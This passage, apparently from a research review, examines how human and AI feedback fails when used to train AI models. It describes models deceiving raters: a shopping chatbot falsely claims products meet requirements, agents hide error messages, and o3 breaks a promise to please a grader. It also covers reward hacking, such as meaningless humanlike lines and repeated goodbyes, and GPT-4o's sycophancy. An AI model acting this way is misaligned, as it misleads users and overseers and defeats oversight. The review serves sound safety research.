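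Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that in their model, if each course of events always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

They also tested a remedy: giving the learning algorithm information about what the rater can see and believes. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where the standard method had chosen a bad one, though the researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck. The remedy can fail because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. No number of comparisons can show how the rater would value each of those two situations, so a reward model that fits every answer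 perfectly may still reward hiding errors.

The raters here are modelled as equations, and their beliefs stay fixed, whereas real people would presumably become more suspicious after discovering a few hidden failures. If the modelled raters knew exactly what the policy was doing and reasoned perfectly, there would be no gap between how well it appeared to perform and how well it actually did.

The model does not include time. An hour spent on the log reveals no more than a second would, as with the videos of OpenAI's simulated robot hand. A judgment can be immediate, confident and reasonable given the evidence, and still train a policy to hide its failures. Quick judgment is enough only if what the rater sees is sufficient to establish the things they care about. Lack of time can cause the same problem, because someone who reads only 50 lines of a 5,000-line log is in the same position as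 someone who received only those 50.

### Rating advice before and after its consequences

Sometimes the evidence a judge needs does not exist yet. A person who asks for advice can tell immediately whether the conversation was pleasant and clear, but they learn whether the advice was good only after following it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that helps people shop. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and buys one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. The researchers defined the true value of the outcome as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the requirement. If the purchase meets the requirement, the value is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible value is 1.

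A large language model played the chatbots' customers and gave all the ratings used in training. Some chatbots were trained on ratings given straight after the conversation. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while the true value to them fell below zero, because the chatbots learned to claim falsely that products met their requirements. Other chatbots were trained on hindsight ratings, for which software simulated the customer's purchase and revealed something about the result before asking for a rating. With these, satisfaction and true value both rose.

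The final test used 200 people recruited online. Each shopped with one of two chatbots and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
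|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost the same, so a shop that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Yet customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

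Immediate ratings correlated with true value for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005) but showed no significant correlation for the other chatbot (p = 0.47), even though people answered the same question at the same point in the conversation. How far anyone can trust a quick rating therefore depends on what the policy has trained on, as well as on the task and the rater.

Thinking for longer would not have helped these customers, because they depended on the chatbot for facts such as a television's resolution. They needed to judge its answers later, once they knew the facts. That later judgment can still be very quick, because a customer who learns that the television isn't 8K is annoyed immediately.

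Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. A simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. Even a rather inaccurate simulation can therefore be useful.

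The shopping task suits this method unusually well because one fact, whether the product meets the requirement, largely determines the outcome. The researchers assigned that requirement, so participants did not risk their own money or have to live with the television they chose. The second rating and the measure of true value also both depend on whether the product met the requirement, so some agreement between them is inevitable. Advice about a career or a medical treatment has consequences that take years to appear and have many causes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture such cases.

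### Reward models that scored well and still failed

Even when people have all the evidence and can judge something immediately and correctly, the reward model has to learn that judgment well enough to stay accurate when a policy is trained against it.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a companion chatbot partly to sound human. They first prompted leading language models to judge whether a line came from a person or a machine. The chatbot soon learned to produce strange lines that fooled the AI judge, and its reward kept rising. The researchers collected these lines as hard test cases and describe them as trivial for people, which is plausible, but they don't report testing people on them.

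They then trained two judges of their own. One saw only the line itself, and the other also saw the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary test cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Trained, sees only the line | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge that sees only the line looks best in this table, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. The policy learned to write natural-sounding lines that made no sense as replies, and the judge could not detect this because it never saw the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found only the judge that also saw the conversation usable for training, despite its poor score on the hard cases. Those cases came from an earlier policy that had exploited a different judge, so scores on them did not predict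 which weaknesses a new policy would find.

Something similar happened with a second reward, for empathy. A reward model that gives each reply a single score reached 98% accuracy on test comparisons, against 93.3% for one that reasons in words before choosing between two replies. But when the researchers trained a policy with the scoring model, the policy's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer, so it had learned to reward length. Having the scoring model compare each reply with a fixed good answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Training was steadier with the reasoning model.

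*Echo-N1* tests quick human judgment only indirectly. Its labels for sounding human recorded who had written each line, so they were correct by construction and could not contain errors from hasty rating. This makes the result more worrying for the claim, because the policy could exploit the reward model even though the question was easy and the labels were perfect. The question left out the conversation, so the reward model did not learn to judge a reply in context. A person chatting with the bot would have done that easily and noticed a senseless reply at once.

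### Learning what the grader wants

In every failure so far, a judge or a reward model approves of something bad. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, investigated a problem that could arise even if the judge were always right. A policy may learn to do what its designers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, the two policies act identically and earn the same reward, so training can't select for the first.

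The researchers tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

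They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader on average in 14 sets of programming tasks, where the beliefs concerned harmless matters of style such as which quotation marks to use. The strength of this trend varied between sets. When the documents instead set users against developers, with no grader involved, the pattern changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from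 33 points to 86.

One transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, shows that the difficulty of judging may matter little. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number. Attached data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model chose to satisfy the grader, even though it is very easy to check whether a number is odd.

The graders in this training run were automated, so the results don't show that models learn to please hurried people in the same way. Højmark and colleagues also measured behaviour after planting false beliefs, and the planting itself may have had side effects. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps just by drawing attention to honesty. But the growing gap is hard to explain unless the later version relied more on its beliefs about what earns reward.

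For human raters, this would limit what good judgments can achieve. Quick and accurate approval can make an agent behave well wherever someone is judging it, which is all that "can effectively improve agents" implies. Approval cannot by itself determine how the agent will behave when it believes that nobody is judging, or that the judge wants something else.

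## What quick user votes did in deployed products

Chatbot users also judge answers, by tapping a thumbs-up or a heart or by picking the better of two. These judgments are quick and natural, since users have no instructions to read and know what they wanted when they asked. Companies have collected millions of these votes and used them to train and rank models, which tests the 2022 claim on a large scale but seldom with proper controls.

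### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

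The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI already trained the model on several reward signals, and it believes the changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI published two accounts, and the earlier one is more definite about the cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model became disingenuous as a result. In the second account, it stated as fact that it had added the thumbs signal, that the model became more sycophantic and that its tests missed this, but it called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. Each change "may have played a part", and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse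 in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the signal contributed.

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. The measures in such tests include thumbs votes and side-by-side preferences. These are much the same kind of judgment as the new training signal, so a flaw that attracts votes in training will usually attract them in the test too.

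Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were also judging by intuition, but they were experienced model designers who spend a lot of time with each new version. The case is therefore evidence against relying on users' reactions to single replies more than against intuitive judgment in general.

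### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta ran a better controlled version of the same experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The signal was the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a reply was to get one.

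The reward model was useful for forecasting changes in how many hearts users gave. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varying the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores below come from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons.

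| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. Replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

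The model's goodbyes were reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

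The users who left those hearts accurately reported that they liked the conversation, but the reward model attributed their approval to the farewell. More careful voting would not have prevented this, but comparing two replies to the same message might have, because both would come at the same point in the conversation. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request.

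Han and colleagues still think the signal is worth using if developers give it a modest weight and check helpfulness, safety and accuracy separately. Their results support this for the middle version, which earned more hearts and showed no obvious repetition, though it was slightly less helpful. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, which they had not yet tried.

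### Impulsive and considered choices

A heart expresses approval, but many products learn instead from clicks and time spent, assuming that people choose what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

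Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as what the person really wants. The user looks at items, such as posts or videos, one after another. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. While the considered self is still interested, each item is worth $v$ on average, and it stays interested after each item with probability $q$. Staying for another item always means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

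The considered self is interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which loses $W$. This gives

$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value to the user} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the value isn't negative. If it is, the considered self stays away altogether. The table shows what happens when $v$ is 2 and $W$ is 1.

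| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the early steps towards the last row, because in both cases the platform changes the content and people stay longer. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions grow until users suddenly quit, even if the platform's only aim was to make them happy.

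Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that every impulsive choice is bad. If content that is harder to put down is also more enjoyable, session length and value to the user can rise together for a while before they diverge. In some cases, such as a host refilling a bowl of salad, it is safe to keep offering more of what people consume.

In this model, the considered self decides whether to visit, so return visits reveal something that session length does not. Before choosing hearts as its signal, Meta checked whether they were associated with return visits. When the share of replies with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only a correlation, and a return visit shows only that the product is worth something to the user. In the fourth row of the table,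 the user keeps coming back even though the visits have lost four fifths of their value.

### Choosing between two answers

Public voting sites avoid the problem with the goodbyes because people compare two answers to the same prompt. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which opened in 2023 and keeps the two models anonymous. The site ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a single score.

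In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site measured how far looks affected the votes. It added style to the formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and formatting, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference affects votes. The differences are proportional, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models were equally strong, one extra unit of normalised length would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

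The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. But it can also remove credit that a model has earned, since an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis does not account for this, and planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

Votes also varied with tone. When Arena had a language model classify the tone of answers, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some people ask a chatbot to insult them.

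Scale AI, which supplied the raters for the 2019 summaries, found a similar preference for length on its own site. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, possibly because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

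If developers train a model on the votes, it learns biases like these. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that making less than 1% of the training data biased is enough to introduce a significant bias towards particular formats.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can also exploit votes without training on them by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the one that voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena votes and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They argue that the best of many noisy scores will be too high, and that large companies benefited most because they tested more versions and received more of the voting data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. They recommend publishing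 every score and limiting the number of private versions.

Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a score, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. A model rated 11 points above another would have a 51.6% chance of beating it.

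Arena also objected to Singh and colleagues' finding that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A language model judges that test, so the result provides little direct evidence about human votes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena's site, and Arena earns money from AI developers.

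Arena's argument about new votes is sound for random errors such as luck. But if a version won because of its cheerful tone, new voters will probably like the tone too. Arena wrote that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, which is true only if "better" means whatever voters prefer. Its own analysis suggests that tone can raise a model's rank without making the model better, because an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking once Arena corrected for style, sentiment and emojis.

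### Haste, ignorance and the choice of questions

These cases show that quick user votes can mislead a company about a product with hundreds of millions of users, even while the company's measurements look good. The companies did not vary how long people took to vote, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from speed.

Some of the voters' errors probably come from a lack of knowledge. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Judging accuracy separately from other qualities made language models significantly better judges, but it didn't significantly help crowdworkers. If they had just overlooked accuracy, a separate question about it should have helped. They may not have known the facts, or may not have checked them.

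The results also depend on who votes and what they ask. On Scale AI's site, the median voter was 31 years old, and 89% of voters had a college degree. Only 4% of the prompts were reasoning tasks. Versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering did better on hard prompts, but there were too few hard prompts to raise their ranking. Even if people who wanted a quick chat judged the answers well, the ranking would be a poor guide for an engineer. At Meta, the hearts came disproportionately from emotional conversations, so a chatbot trained on them learned mostly what pleases people in those conversations.

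Separating these causes would require showing the same pairs of answers to similar people and varying how long they had to judge them.

### How the votes stand in 2026

Votes have become more valuable commercially. Arena had collected more than five million by February 2026 and uses them to choose which model answers each prompt in one of its products. By June, its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

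The votes barely separate the leading models, however. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points in the third week of November and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. On the usual Elo scale, a 24-point gap means the first model would beat the seventh only about 53% of the time.

New ways of collecting votes have also brought new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added both effects to its formula, as it had with length.

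Arena no longer relies only on votes between answers to evaluate agents that carry out long tasks. Its guide lists four measures: whether users confirm that the task is done, whether they praise or complain, how well the agent responds to corrections, and how often it makes mistakes with computer commands. The first three still depend on users noticing what went wrong. On the third, agents originally earned credit only for fixing a mistake after a correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it. Arena changed this in September, and in October it added an index of failures that users can easily miss, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

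## Experiments in helping or replacing the human judge

When raters can't judge something quickly and reliably, a developer can help them or have a program or another AI model judge instead. Helping them is the smaller change, because the reward still comes from people's judgements.

### Building slow judgments out of quick ones

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that nobody can evaluate unaided. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can judge. That agent helps people judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on. One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would take far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train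 the helpers with ordinary reward models.

If this works, people only need to be able to judge the helpers' work quickly, and then the novel with the helpers' reports in front of them. Leike and colleagues compare the argument to a proof by induction, in which each trustworthy agent makes it possible to train the next.

The evaluation has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the plot comes from another book, the author agent is not penalized for copying it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps.

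Errors could also build up from one agent to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let $e_k$ be the error rate at step $k$, $b$ the errors that people add at every step, and $r$ the number of new errors that each of the helper's errors causes:

$$e_k = r\,e_{k-1} + b$$

Suppose $b$ is 2%. If people catch half the helper's errors, so that $r$ is 0.5, the error rate rises from 2% to 3% to 3.5% and never passes 4%. If each of the helper's errors causes 1.5 new ones, the rate rises from 2% to 5% to 9.5%, then to 16% at the fourth step. Long chains are therefore safe only if people and helpers together remove errors faster than they pass them on.

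In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a simple version with novels. Software cut each book into sections, and a model summarised each section. The software then joined about a dozen of these summaries, the model summarised the result, and the process repeated until one summary covered the book. Raters compared two summaries of the same section, or of the same joined summaries, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that judgments of whole books would have cost over 50 times as much each.

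The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. The others usually included important events, but often left out important details or missed the broader context. The training probably contributed to this, because the reward for summarising a section depended on that section alone. Keeping a small detail from chapter 2 that explains the ending earned no extra reward.

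Judging summaries of a book's sections separately can also leave too much detail in the summary of the whole book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, written by a version of the model trained only to imitate people, mentions that he introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. Someone judging a summary of those few pages might well want her included, but she has no obvious place in a short summary of the book.

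Wu and colleagues found that extra training on the lowest level generally led to better-rated summaries one level up, though they did not measure how far errors built up. Their models could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so the book had to be split up for the models as well as for the raters. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, but raters still can't read one quickly.

### Critiques

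Confirming a mistake that someone else has pointed out is often easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's criticism is that the story is set in a video game. A rater can confirm this just by looking back at the story, which mentions Minecraft.

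People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The more convincing test used summaries that other people had written to be misleading. The researchers knew the flaw in each of these summaries, and raters with critiques found it 50% more often than raters without them.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to spot. They also compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew. A rater may therefore miss flaws that the model could detect but did not explain.

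OpenAI later trained critic models to review computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred the critics' reviews to human reviews in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The critics also caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject good code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

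The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. The critics had trained only on code, but most of those tasks did not involve code.

### When help makes people worse at judging

Critiques are useful only if people can tell the good ones from the bad. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by asking people to decide whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The team built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict and a confidence level.

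The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Overall, seeing the output did not significantly improve their accuracy.

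Raters who saw only the search results and quotations did better, with 73.3% accuracy overall compared with 69.3% without help. They improved when the fact-checker was right and did no worse when it was wrong. In another round, the researchers collected several ratings per sentence from people who saw this evidence. Combining the majority verdicts with the fact-checker's confident ones raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

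Showing raters a verdict can also make their errors systematic, since people who copy an AI's answer all copy its mistakes.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the full output with the confidence level now made them significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues credit practice for the improvement, but raters had also slowed from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to 13 across the groups in the later one, so they may have done better partly because they took more time.

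Giving people more time helped little in another set of trials. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw an AI's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the AI's answers were usually right. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. Experts had confirmed that whenever the AI's answer was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead towards the right one.

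The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the freelancers would have done about as well by accepting every answer and skipping roughly 16 hours of research. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

These results count against the idea that judging slowly can make up for a lack of knowledge. A careful reader who starts from a plausible answer may mostly find support for it. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, 192 people discussed questions with an AI for about seven minutes each. Reading the AI's arguments for both possible answers beforehand did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong.

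### Debate

Debate takes this further by having two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Its strongest justification is that an opponent as capable as the model making a false argument will be looking for the flaw, so the judge only has to recognise the flaw once the opponent has explained it. In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and results were mixed when the judge had all the information.

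In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported early research. For one group, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the answer, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

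Chance could easily have produced the final difference of nine percentage points between the two groups, because the percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other. The researchers also assigned the adviser each side equally often, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time, whereas the AI in the trials by Recchia and colleagues was wrong much less often.

A judgment that is right 57.6% of the time is also a poor training label. By the earlier formula, it supplies at most 0.017 bits, so matching one perfect comparison would take nearly 60 such judgments. Combining judges helped, as accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them when Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted them by confidence. Discussing the debates in groups added nothing. Confidence was also informative, since people who were at least 85% confident after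 the debate were right 75% of the time.

AI judges responded less predictably. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They had weaker AI models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by reducing the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. With a critic, the judge rejected correct answers about as often as without one.

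In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern resembles that of the raters who copied the fact-checker. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, raters could get most of the benefit of a debate from one short objection.

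### Training with an opponent

These trials tested whether debate improves verdicts on finished answers. A reward must also stay reliable while a policy is trained to maximise it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without seeing the correct answers.

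In the debate version, the policy also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a third version, a program set the reward by comparing each final answer with an answer key. In the other versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

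| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The results after the peak matter more than these small differences. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a reward that stays reliable if they train past that point.

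The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Since people also tend to favour longer answers, debates with human judges may well need similar limits.

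### Checking with a program

The answer key worked best, which fits the argument in Jason Wei's 2025 essay on verification. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by scoring huge numbers of attempts, so training should go well when scoring is accurate and takes little effort. Besides the conditions described earlier, Wei requires that a computer can check many solutions at once and that the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

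Automated tests still depend on human judgment, but that judgment can be slow because it happens only once, before training. Someone can spend a week writing tests for a program, and a computer can then apply them a million times. The tests have to be thorough, or the policy may learn to pass them without writing correct programs, as happened in work by Wen and colleagues.

In mathematics, software such as the proof checker Lean can mechanically confirm every step of a formal proof. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, so no rater could judge it even in weeks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, but the statement is far shorter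 than the proof.

However, a checkable proof does not show what reward trained the model that wrote it. Developers may have used a proof checker as the reward during training, or only to sort good attempts from bad ones afterwards. Such proofs show that checking need not depend on slow human judgment, but they do not directly confirm Wei's claim about training.

Most requests to a chatbot are only partly checkable. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine a reward model trained on human preferences with separate checks:

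$$\text{reward} = \lambda \times \text{preference score} + \sum_i w_i \times \text{check}_i$$

where $\lambda$ and each $w_i$ are weights, which they set to 1. A language model reads the request and decides which checks apply. If the request sets a word limit, for example, the software writes and runs a short script that counts the words. To check facts, it looks for claims on which two answers differ and examines only those.

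In the hardest test of following instructions, where the worse answer broke just one requirement, the preference model alone chose the better answer 59.5% of the time and the combined system 78.0%. On difficult pairs of chat answers, accuracy rose from 34.6%, worse than guessing, to 60.2%. However, only the scripts are programs in Wei's sense. The factual check relied on a language model's own knowledge, and letting it search the web slightly reduced the overall score.

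### AI judges with written scoring guides

When a program can't check the work, developers can write a scoring guide, or rubric, and have an AI model apply it. People can then take their time deciding what good work looks like, and the model can apply their conclusions to thousands of cases without the fatigue that affects human judges.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, wrote such guides for agents that use software tools. For planning tasks, the guide gives an agent the lowest score on a five-point scale if it claims to have used a tool it never called, or reports facts that contradict what the tool returned. Three AI judges scored each trajectory, and the researchers took the middle score. If the scores differed by two points or more, the trajectory went through another AI review.

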